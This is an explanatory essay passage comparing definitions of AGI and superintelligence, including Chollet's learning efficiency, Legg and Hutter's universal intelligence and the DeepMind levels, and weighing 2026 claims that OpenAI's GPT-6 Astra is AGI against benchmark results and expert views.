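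Hendrycks and colleagues test abilities separately because a system can use a strength to work around a weakness, which they call a "capability contortion". For example, a model that cannot form lasting memories can reread a whole set of documents for every question, and one with unreliable recall can search the web. The researchers argue that rereading takes a lot of computation and breaks down on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. The DeepMind approach treats a workaround that gets the task done as equal to any other method. The two definitions could therefore give different results for a system that did every task on a long list well but could not remember anything from the day before.

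Hendrycks and colleagues define a score of 100% as the level of a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every area of the test, which is a higher standard than having a degree. Their sample questions include the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of the Guardian Council in Iran, and many graduates could not answer both. But the test does not require the combined expertise of all professions, as a long enough list of skilled tasks might.

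The scores depend partly on judgment, because the definition describes tasks and gives examples but has no fixed set of questions that a computer can mark. Hendrycks and colleagues expect different people to grade the same system and reach their own estimates. The lack of fixed questions makes it harder for a developer to train a system on the exact test, and testers can reword questions to check whether it has memorised the answers. However, two competent graders might disagree about whether a system has reached 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues weight the abilities equally but accept that other weights would be reasonable. They recommend publishing the full profile of scores because a system could score 90% overall and still be unable to remember anything new.

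### How efficiently a system learns

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can give a system as much built-in knowledge or practice as a task requires. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start (its priors), how much practice it had (its experience), and how far the new tasks differ from what it had practised.

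Suppose two people who have never played chess reach the same level, one after 50 games and the other after 5,000. They are equally skilled, but by this definition the first has shown more intelligence. A chess program built with every good move already in it would show no intelligence, however well it played.

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI benchmarks to test this idea. In the original type of puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles are meant to be easy for ordinary people and to require little specialist knowledge, and the organisers keep some of them secret so that developers cannot train on them. Systems are compared with people seeing a puzzle for the first time. According to Aguilera Briones, the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the private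 puzzles in the second version of the benchmark, a result that does not cover 2026 systems.

Chollet's definition sets no pass mark for AGI. But he says general AI should be compared with human intelligence and start from similar knowledge, so a natural standard would be learning new tasks as efficiently as people do. The percentage of puzzles a system solves measures skill directly, but not learning efficiency. It is good evidence of efficient learning only if the system has not practiced extensively on similar puzzles.

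*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, accepts learning efficiency as one manifestation of intelligence but questions whether it captures everything people ordinarily mean by the word. An experienced doctor who has stopped learning new skills, for example, can still reason well about a patient. There is also a risk that the benchmark only measures talent for a particular kind of puzzle. Aguilera Briones reports the defenders' reply that the puzzles are varied and easy for people, so failing them exposes a real weakness. This is a better argument about failure than about success, because a system that can do the puzzles may still lack a great deal.

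### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "AGI", and his fellow AI researcher Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence without referring to people at all. They began with the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they expressed it as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent, which could be a person, an animal or a program.
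- μ (mu) is an environment, such as a game or a maze. At each step it gives the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent chooses an action.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight given to the environment, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
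- Σ means adding up the results for every environment that a computer could in principle produce and in which the total reward is limited.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. In *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter explain that simpler ones therefore have to count for more. An environment that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, while one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. If the maximum reward is the same, a perfect result in the first environment adds as much to the score as perfect results in 1,024 environments like the second.

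The formula gives each agent a score but sets no threshold for general intelligence. It has no comparison group, and human-level performance does not correspond to any special value of the sum. One could use a typical adult's score as the threshold, but nobody could calculate it because no program can compute K(μ) for every environment, which *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) lists among the formula's main limitations. The score also depends on which idealised computer one uses to measure the length of programs, a choice that *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls "highly nontrivial". Changing the computer changes the weights and may change which of two agents scores higher.

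The agent with the highest possible score is Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical ideal that nobody can build because its choices are not computable either. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the original measure as a theoretical definition unsuitable for testing real agents directly. Legg and Hutter suggested replacing K with a computable measure of complexity. That would make practical tests possible, but it would not remove the objection in *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) that the formula gives very high weight to the simplest problems, while people tend to associate intelligence with difficult ones.

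### One system under several rules

An invented example shows how much the pass mark matters. Testers compare a system with skilled adults in ten abilities, and it stands at these percentiles:

99, 99, 95, 95, 90, 85, 80, 60, 20, 5

Suppose a system is at or above the median in eight out of ten abilities. It is AGI if the definition requires at least median performance in most abilities, but not if it requires this in all of them. Morris and colleagues mention a 90% requirement as an example of a rule someone might adopt, and the system would fail that too.

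The choice remains even if the results are combined into one number. The mean of the ten scores is 728 ÷ 10 = 72.8, the geometric mean (the tenth root of their product) is about 56.4, and the minimum is 5. If the rule requires at least 50, the system passes on either mean but fails on the minimum.

These measures differ in how far a strength can make up for a weakness. Raising the 60 to 99 would increase the ordinary mean by 3.9 points, almost as much as the 4.5 points gained by raising the 5 to 50. The geometric mean would rise by about 2.9 points in the first case and 14.6 in the second. The minimum would stay the same in the first case and rise to 20, the score of the next weakest ability, in the second.

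Hendrycks and colleagues use a total that falls between an ordinary mean and a minimum. Each ability contributes at most 10%, so being far better than people at mathematics cannot compensate for a poor memory. Suppose the invented system earned full marks wherever it reached the median and proportionately less below it. Its total would be 80 + 4 + 1 = 85%, still short of the 100% needed to pass. A geometric mean would penalise weaknesses more severely, giving both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a total of zero because each has at least one zero in its profile. It therefore would not show the large improvement between them.

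The list of abilities also affects the result. If testers split each of the two weakest abilities into five, and the system was below the median in all ten, it would reach the median in only 8 of 18 abilities. It would then fail even the "most" rule, although the system itself had not changed. Percentiles also hide some differences, because they only rank people. Two systems at the 99th percentile in arithmetic may differ greatly in speed and accuracy.

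Each family of definitions would treat the invented system differently.

| What the definition measures | Compared with | Pass mark | Result for the invented system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance across tasks | Adults with the relevant skill | Median or better on "most" tasks, for Competent AGI | Passes if "most" means over half, fails if it means 90% |
| Economic value | "Humans" | Better at most economically valuable work | Unknown without a test of its work and autonomy |
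| Profile of mental abilities | A well-educated adult | 100% across ten abilities | Almost certainly fails because of its two weak abilities |
| Learning efficiency | People facing unfamiliar tasks | None stated | Unknown, because the percentiles measure existing skill |
| Universal intelligence | Nobody | None | No verdict |

Better testing could replace the two unknowns with results, but it would not settle what "most" means in the first row or which row's definition to use.

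### Judging the definitions

Aguilera Briones designed his framework of June 2026 for that last problem. It uses five criteria to rate how well definitions of AGI would support a public verdict. A definition should state a test that independent people could carry out, and it should require real breadth, so that nobody can pass by choosing favourable tasks. It should also make clear whether a system has to act autonomously, and state precisely what the system must match. The standard should stay stable, so that people can compare results from different years. He rates each definition high, partial or low on each criterion and does not add the ratings together, because a total would hide the differences he wants people to see.

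He separates the DeepMind levels from a looser "performance" family of definitions, which count a system as AGI if it matches or exceeds people on most cognitive tasks but don't specify which tasks or which people.

| Family | Usable test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose performance | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic value | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
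| DeepMind levels | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Mental abilities | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Learning efficiency | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

Some of these ratings are debatable. The mental abilities test gets a high mark for usability because human ability tests have standard procedures, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect different graders to give different scores. Learning efficiency gets only a partial mark for stability because the second ARC-AGI benchmark was harder than the first, so their scores are hard to compare.

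In a separate audit, Aguilera Briones records who wrote each definition, what they might gain from a particular verdict, who certifies that a system has passed, whether outsiders can check or appeal the verdict, and who can change the standard. He argues that a technically good definition may still be a poor public standard if the company that benefits from the verdict also delivers it, though he does not treat an interest in the outcome as proof that a definition is wrong. OpenAI wrote its charter, has financial reasons to care when AGI arrives, and names no outside certifier. DeepMind researchers wrote the levels and made the first ratings. The ARC-AGI competition is open to outsiders, but its organisers design the puzzles.

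He then applied the definitions to the strong claim that AGI has already arrived because generative AI systems outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using sources from 2024 and 2025, he found that the claim could hold only under the loose performance definitions, and only if people accepted the chosen tasks as broad enough. On the DeepMind levels, the systems rated as Emerging. The tests of mental abilities and learning efficiency did not support the claim either, and the economic definition could not settle it without evidence that AI could replace most workers. He also considered the view of Blili-Hamelin and colleagues that intelligence is too value-laden for a single definition, which rules out a yes-or-no verdict.

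He attributes much of the claim's appeal to the phrase "well-educated adult". Hendrycks and colleagues use the same phrase, but they require a system to match such a person across all ten abilities, whereas the claim covers only "many" tasks. Someone who hears the claim may assume the systems meet the stricter standard.

People who think AGI has arrived can reply that the stricter standards are unreasonable. If a system can do most of what an educated adult is paid to do, it may seem perverse to deny that it is AGI because it has a poor memory or struggles with artificial puzzles. Aguilera Briones accepts that this argument has force, but he regards it as a reason to choose one definition over another. He thinks supporters should defend that choice openly and not treat it as settled.

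His own results need some caution because he selected the definitions, wrote the strong claim, assembled the loose performance definition from several sources and did all the scoring himself. The claim is about performance on selected tasks, so it is not surprising that it could be certified only under a performance definition with no fixed list of tasks. The evidence also covers different systems, since the DeepMind paper rated chatbots available in 2023 and the mental abilities test included GPT-5. Aguilera Briones acknowledges that he has not shown that others would give the same ratings, and he published his scoring rules so that they could try.

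## Does any system of 2026 count as AGI?

In September 2026 the president of OpenAI suggested that AGI had arrived with the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, and the chief executive of Nvidia said so outright. Astra is AGI under the loosest definitions, but so were chatbots released three years earlier. Under stricter definitions, it either falls short or lacks the test results needed to decide.

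### What Brockman and Huang said

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. At the press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He expected people to look back and date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and thought "it might be about this model" (Information Age, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026). He was firmer about his own view, saying "For me personally, I do think we're there" (TechRepublic, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*), but left it "up to the reader to decide" whether Astra qualified (The Next Web, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026). He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era", which Axios used in its headline (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

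A reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration. Brockman answered that AGI no longer had contractual consequences, as it once did under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, takes this to mean that AGI has become a marketing term. According to Information Age, Altman himself had recently called it an "irrelevant marketing term". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold", but did not settle on which.

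Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was less cautious, writing on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". He congratulated OpenAI and said that the company had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were coming. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February and stood to sell it those chips. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Nobody can check Huang's claim without a definition, though his financial interest doesn't make it false.

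Huang had made a claim that was easier to check in March, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already been achieved. Fortune (2026) reported that Fridman had asked whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that Huang did not mention this condition in September. The analyst Gil Luria told her that the idea remains "a hypothetical" until an AI agent or one person with an AI model builds such a company. According to TechSpot, Huang had described the AGI milestone as senseless on a recent earnings call.

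On 10 September the AGI Society, a research association with its own conference and journal, published a comparison of Astra with earlier tests of general intelligence. The society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. The Next Web disagrees about Brockman, saying that he used OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans", but none of his quoted remarks contains it. The phrase would not have made his claim much more precise. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation researcher at the University of Sydney, asked in Information Age which humans it refers to, at what tasks, and with what tools and memory.

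### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

OpenAI's strongest evidence came from ARC-AGI-3, the third of the benchmarks based on Chollet's idea of learning efficiency. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, rather than puzzles on a grid. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting, then plan how to reach the goal. People can solve all of the games.

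*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, gives Astra two scores: 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness. The difference comes from how each harness, the software around a model during a test, handles memory. On the Standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations, so the model could build on its earlier work. On this harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

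Which score to use is debatable. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies' models because it gives every model the same conditions, and expects a future AGI to be able to solve the games that way. A defender of the higher score could say that a human player remembers what she was thinking a moment ago, so a harness that discards a model's reasoning puts it at an unnatural disadvantage. ARC Prize ran both tests, and the Provider Adapter uses memory features that OpenAI designed, although The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the 99.9% to OpenAI's own harness. I think the higher score shows what Astra can do with good support, and comparing it with the lower score shows how much Astra still depends on that support.

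Astra also learned the games in few actions. ARC Prize had earlier tested about 500 members of the public and recorded, for each level, the median number of actions among those who completed it. On the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The median excludes people who did not finish the level, so Astra was compared with the more successful players. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this respect.

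Even so, ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. It defines AGI as a system that can learn every skill people can learn, just as efficiently. The benchmark covers only a small part of that, because its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Much of what people learn to do, such as running a classroom, has none of these features. When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard after seeing Astra's result.

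However, the foundation keeps building harder benchmarks as models improve, and it is now considering tests of open-ended innovation. A new benchmark can reveal tasks that people learn easily and machines do not, but it cannot show that no other such tasks remain.

### Computer use, long tasks and reliability

Astra's other results are uneven. AGI Society collected these scores, most of which come from OpenAI:

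| Benchmark | What it tests | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Expert-level mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Using a computer through its screen | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional work | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Software and system administration by typed commands | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Difficult academic questions | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Business tasks that involve several applications | 41.4% |

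These percentages do not place Astra on the DeepMind scale, which compares systems with skilled adults, because a score of 58% might be better or worse than a professional would get on the same tasks. The AGI Society found that nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the abilities that researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence. Its list of earlier proposals includes Turing's imitation game, for which it had to rely on evidence from previous GPT models. The list also includes several tests that a text-based benchmark cannot replace, such as Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine must enter an unfamiliar home and make a cup of coffee.

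Independent results are weaker than OpenAI's. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Astra did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on an index that combines several benchmarks. Astra also fell in the firm's rankings on a set of workplace tasks from 44 occupations, and did worse than Sol in tests of customer support, scientific programming and reasoning about long documents. These results are surprising for a model that is supposed to belong to a new category, though an average can hide a large improvement in one ability.

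OpenAI also revised some of its scores around the launch. A draft for journalists gave 98.6% for ARC-AGI-3, and the published page gave 99.9%. ARC Prize's results include both figures, 98.6% at Astra's maximum reasoning effort and 99.9% at a lower setting, so OpenAI probably switched to the better one. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, attributed the changing figures to "benchmaxxing", the practice of rerunning tests with small changes until the score peaks. A score chosen this way shows the best a model can do, which may be well above what an ordinary user gets.

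Brockman emphasized computer use most. Previously, someone usually had to write a custom connection between an AI model and each piece of software. A model that can read a screen and use a mouse and keyboard can, in principle, work with any program a person can. According to TechSpot, Astra took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld, compared with 75 for Sol. But a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 is still more than a quarter short of full marks, and people who delegate a task want to know how often it will go wrong.

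METR's "time horizon" combines reliability with the length of a task. A model's 50% horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Its 80% horizon is the length it completes four times out of five, which is shorter. There appears to be no published horizon of either kind for Astra, but a simple model shows how large the gap can be. Suppose a system is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of work. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

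P(t) = e^(−λt)

where λ (lambda) is the rate of fatal mistakes. Setting P(t) to 0.5 gives t = 0.693/λ, and setting it to 0.8 gives t = 0.223/λ. The 80% horizon is therefore about a third of the 50% horizon. A system with a 50% horizon of ten hours could manage tasks of about three hours and 13 minutes at 80% reliability, and tasks of less than nine minutes at 99%.

Real systems need not follow this curve, because they can notice and correct their own mistakes. But the calculation shows that a figure of ten hours does not mean a system can replace someone for a day. Most definitions of AGI do not state how reliable the system has to be. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that he had asked GPT-5.6 to move his old playlists from iTunes to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. This was one task on an earlier model. Most benchmarks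 would count it as a success, but it would fail under a definition that requires autonomy.

### One general system or several capable ones?

Within days of the claims about Astra, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations that describe fluid flow always have smooth solutions. The proof would be a major mathematical result if correct. But according to the AGI Society, an internal model more capable than Astra produced it, and OpenAI then used Astra to translate it into a formal language and verify it. When the AGI Society published its comparison, mathematicians outside OpenAI had not yet settled whether the proof was correct.

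The proof is evidence about what OpenAI can build, but it says little about whether Astra is AGI. It is easy to confuse two claims here:

- For every task, there is some AI system that can do it.
- There is some AI system that can do every task.

The second claim does not follow from the first. Every Olympic event has a winner, but no athlete wins every event. If one model proves theorems, another drives a car and a third fills in tax returns, the three together can do more than any one of them. The internal model might be more general than Astra, but a proof only shows that it is good at mathematics.

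A company could combine several models into one product that sends each request to the most suitable model. The product could count as a single system under definitions based purely on performance, since its internal structure is irrelevant to them. But it would have to choose the right model without a person's help and carry information between models, so testers would need to test the whole product rather than add up its parts' best scores.

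Tools raise the same problem. In another experiment, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code while it played the games, and Astra wrote small programs to find routes through mazes and predict where patrols would go. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and does not compare them directly with the results of people who had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

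### The case that AGI is already here

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had reached this conclusion long before Astra. In their 2023 essay they argued that the language models of the time were AGI because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, restated the argument to Musser in September 2026. He considers generality independent of skill, so he thinks the first large language models were already general even though they were barely articulate. Developers train a language model to predict the next word in a text, but predicting words well requires grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world. He suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system able to master it can go on to an open-ended range of tasks. The model can call on other programs for tasks it does poorly.

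People who lose the ability to speak or understand words through brain damage can still do maths, play chess and compose music, so human reasoning can work without language. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean separation between language and reasoning. Even if he is right, his argument for calling them AGI is about breadth and sets almost no minimum level of skill. Morris and colleagues also rated the chatbots of 2023 as "Emerging" AGI, so the disagreement is over whether systems at that level should be called AGI without a qualifier.

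Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, of the University of California San Diego, require more than breadth. In a comment for *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), they also ask for depth, by which they mean strong performance in fields such as mathematics, science, practical reasoning and creative work. According to an account by Johnson for the university, they consider three increasingly demanding tiers of evidence:

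- Turing-test tier: basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a study by other San Diego researchers in March 2025, people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, more often than they did the real humans.
- Expert tier: gold-medal performance in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- Superhuman tier: revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

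Chen and colleagues argue that leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that requiring the third would exclude almost every human being. Their main principle is to ask no more of a machine than of an individual person. They reason that general intelligence cannot require perfection or complete knowledge because no person has either, and that a model's invented facts do not disqualify it because people have false memories. They consider a body that can move unnecessary because Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They also think that autonomy matters for safety but is not part of intelligence, and that business leaders have confused the issue by demanding perfect reliability or instant learning.

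This is a good reply to anyone who uses "AGI" to mean a machine that never makes mistakes. Each exemption is also reasonable by itself. For example, someone with severe amnesia cannot form lasting memories, but we do not usually say she has lost her general intelligence. It is less clear that the exemptions can be combined. A person with one of these limitations usually has most other human abilities, whereas a machine could have a collection of gaps that no person has, and Chen and colleagues' principle does not specify how many gaps are too many.

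Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reject the evidence offered for AGI. They argue that a benchmark isolates a narrow skill and often rewards systems trained on similar questions, so success may not carry over to even slightly different situations. They also argue that the same behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, even when the pictures were new to them, but nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason about people.

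The most relevant example compares people and language models as judges of how reliable news sources are. The two often gave the same ratings. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to express doubt or withhold judgment, while the models tended to answer confidently. This is a difference in behaviour as well as in process, so it should count even for someone who only cares what a system can do.

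Some of their other arguments are weaker. They cite a forecast that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but economic effects depend on much more than ability. They also accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening the original meaning of AGI, citing Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence among others, but that definition sets no threshold for machines to meet. Most of their evidence comes from models older than Astra, though no one could say that the same problems no longer apply until a newer model had been tested on them.

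### The case that AGI is not here yet

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, expects AGI within a few years but thinks some essential abilities are still missing. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports four problems that he identified in April 2026:

- Continual learning: models do not automatically update what they know when they meet something new.
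- Memory: they lose track of important details in long conversations and tasks.
- Reasoning: they solve difficult mathematical problems but still make basic logical mistakes.
- Consistency: their performance varies too much.

Brockman sees memory differently. In the Stratechery interview, he said it does not matter whether a system stores memories inside the model or in notes it writes for itself, as long as it can learn from people and adapt to their needs. He is surprised by how far models have got with notes alone. The two ARC-AGI-3 scores give both men some support. Astra did fairly well with only its own notes, but it needed its preserved reasoning to do almost perfectly. The games do not test whether it can learn something and use it a month later. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition makes this ability essential, and GPT-5 scored zero for it.

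Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects to how much training material models need. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not have to take in the whole internet. Astra's efficient play on ARC-AGI-3 does not meet this objection, because ARC Prize counted only the actions Astra took inside each game, not the enormous amount of text and computation used to train the model. Chollet's definition takes this prior experience into account. But Bach's standard is higher than matching people, since he wants a system that is more compact than a human being, has read much less, and learns and reasons much better.

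Marcus relies on ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, chose for a bet at the end of 2024. They regard success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality. According to Roytburg, the tasks include writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, laughing at the right moments in a film, and mastering a new video game within hours. The forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes Marcus as writing at Astra's launch that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten.

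The tasks are varied, which makes the test hard to pass by training on past questions. However, some require more than ordinary human ability. Few well-educated adults could write an Oscar-winning screenplay, and Forrester complains that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. Failing those tasks would show that Astra is not an exceptional all-rounder, but failing to follow a film would be much better evidence that it lacks an ability most people have.

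Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, uses an easier comparison. He told Information Age that he would eat his hat if Astra could do all the "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do". This was a prediction, since he had not named one that it couldn't do. It also depends on a strict definition of AGI as matching all human cognitive abilities, which a single failure would rule out. He doubts that one test could ever establish generality. Rebecca Johnson also denies that Astra has achieved AGI, arguing that no definition is stable enough to judge it by. That seems to me a reason to give no verdict rather than a negative one.

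Halperin looks for signs of AGI in the economy. He argues that if investors expected AGI to make growth much faster, real interest rates (rates after inflation) would rise by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of growth. Rates have risen by three or four points since 2021, partly because technology companies are borrowing and spending heavily, but Astra's release added little. Halperin also cites a study by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term government bond yields usually fell slightly around major model releases. These movements are evidence of what investors expect AI to do to growth, and investors could be wrong.

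### Verdicts on Astra

OpenAI planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, but abandoned the rollout over safety concerns, according to Live Science. The verdicts below are therefore about GPT-6 Astra and would need revising if new results appeared.

| Definition or standard | Is Astra AGI? | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Broad ability through language (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Yes, as were the models of 2023 | None, because the standard sets almost no minimum level |
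| Breadth and expert-level depth (Chen and colleagues) | Probably, since they accepted earlier models | An agreed limit on how many gaps are acceptable |
| "Competent AGI" (Morris and colleagues) | Undecided | A comparison with skilled adults over a wide, agreed set of tasks |
| Better than people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Not shown | Proof that it can do most jobs reliably with little supervision |
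| "Generally smarter than humans" (OpenAI) | No verdict possible | A statement of which people and which tasks |
| A well-educated adult's full range of abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Not shown | A score for all ten abilities, especially storing new memories |
| Learning any human skill as efficiently as people do (ARC Prize) | Not shown | Tests of open-ended skills outside closed games |
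| Eight of ten varied tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | No, on Marcus's account at the launch | Success on at least eight tasks |
| Starting a company and growing it to $1 billion (Fridman's question to Huang) | Not shown | Such a company |

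## What would count as an instance of superintelligence?

A superintelligence has to surpass people in virtually every field, but definitions differ on which people it must surpass and by how much. A system could do better than any individual and still achieve far less than a whole research field can. Superhuman results in chess or mathematics do not meet any of the main definitions. Human-written tests stop being useful once a system can answer every question.

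### Individuals, experts and research fields

Bostrom's 2014 definition requires an intellect to greatly exceed "humans" without specifying which humans. A system might play chess like a strong club player, know as much law as an experienced solicitor, speak Japanese like a professional interpreter, and reach a similar standard in every other field. It would greatly exceed an ordinary adult in each field, but thousands of specialists could beat it in any of them. Bostrom probably meant something stronger, as his 1998 definition suggests, but the 2014 wording does not clearly exclude this system.

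Morris and colleagues place a general system at their top level only if it outperforms every human being over a wide range of tasks. A system slightly better than the best person in each field would qualify. They add that a superintelligence might have abilities that no person has, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals.

Other definitions compare the system with groups of people. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, defines a superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. It must do this for virtually all tasks, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The hypothetical experts have only the technology and knowledge of 2010. Without a fixed date, the standard would rise as people got better tools, and in the extreme case the experts could match a superintelligence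 by building one and using it to solve the problem.

The DeepMind researchers also considered calling a system superintelligent when adding a large group of people to it no longer improves the results. They rejected this "human obsolescence" definition because people using AI might achieve far more than people alone, which could make the standard much higher. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* also compares superintelligence with collective human expertise. It calls a system "full" AGI if it works at or above the level of top experts in essentially every cognitive task, so a machine that Morris and colleagues would call a superintelligence might only be an AGI by this definition.

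These standards are far apart. Twenty thousand experts working for ten years put in 200,000 person-years. A system might do slightly better work than the best person in every field and work 30 times as fast. In the one year allowed, one copy of it would do the equivalent of 30 person-years of work, and 7,000 copies would do 210,000.

| System | Greatly exceeds an ordinary adult | Beats every individual | Beats 20,000 experts with ten years |
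|---|---|---|---|
| As good as a typical specialist in every field | Yes | No | No |
| Slightly better than the best person in every field and 30 times as fast | Yes | Yes | No |
| 7,000 copies of the system in the row above | Yes | Yes | Possibly, if the copies can share out the work |

*From AGI to ASI* allows a single superintelligence to consist of millions of copies of a model, so whether a model qualifies can depend on how many computers its owner has.

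*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) tries to turn the comparison with expert teams into a statistical test. It groups tasks into families and calculates a margin for each family:

m = (q_A − q_H) / (s / √n)

Here q_A and q_H are the average scores of the AI and the experts, s is the standard deviation of the difference between their scores on each task, and n is the number of tasks. The proposal suggests a margin of at least 2 and also requires the system to keep improving itself. If s is 10 points, the AI needs a lead of 2 points on 100 tasks but only 0.2 points on 10,000. The formula is useful for testing whether a lead is real, but a lead of 0.2 points is too small to show that the AI "greatly exceeds" the experts.

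### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the book, summarises:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. The outside world would seem very slow to it.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that interact. It is best at work that divides into parts, and it improves when someone adds members or organises them better.
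- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, without necessarily being faster.

According to Leo and Pablo's *Collective superintelligence*, Bostrom counts a group as a collective superintelligence only if its performance across many very general domains vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system. This standard, like his 1998 definition, excludes ordinary companies.

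The 7,000 copies in the table combine speed with numbers. They could outperform a research field without having any idea that a talented person couldn't reach with enough time. The quality form is harder to define. Someone with unlimited paper and patience could follow any computer program by hand, so in principle she could reproduce anything a quality superintelligence worked out. But it might take her longer than the age of the universe, and like Searle in his Chinese room, she wouldn't need to understand the result. The distinction therefore depends on what people can do in practice.

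### Chess, proteins and mathematics

Deep Blue and AlphaFold are narrow, however well they perform. According to *AI as IA* (2025), Bostrom allowed for such cases as "domain-specific" superintelligences, which vastly surpass people in one field and are no use outside it. A chess program that beats every human player belongs to that category, and a Go program that does the same would be a second, separate member.

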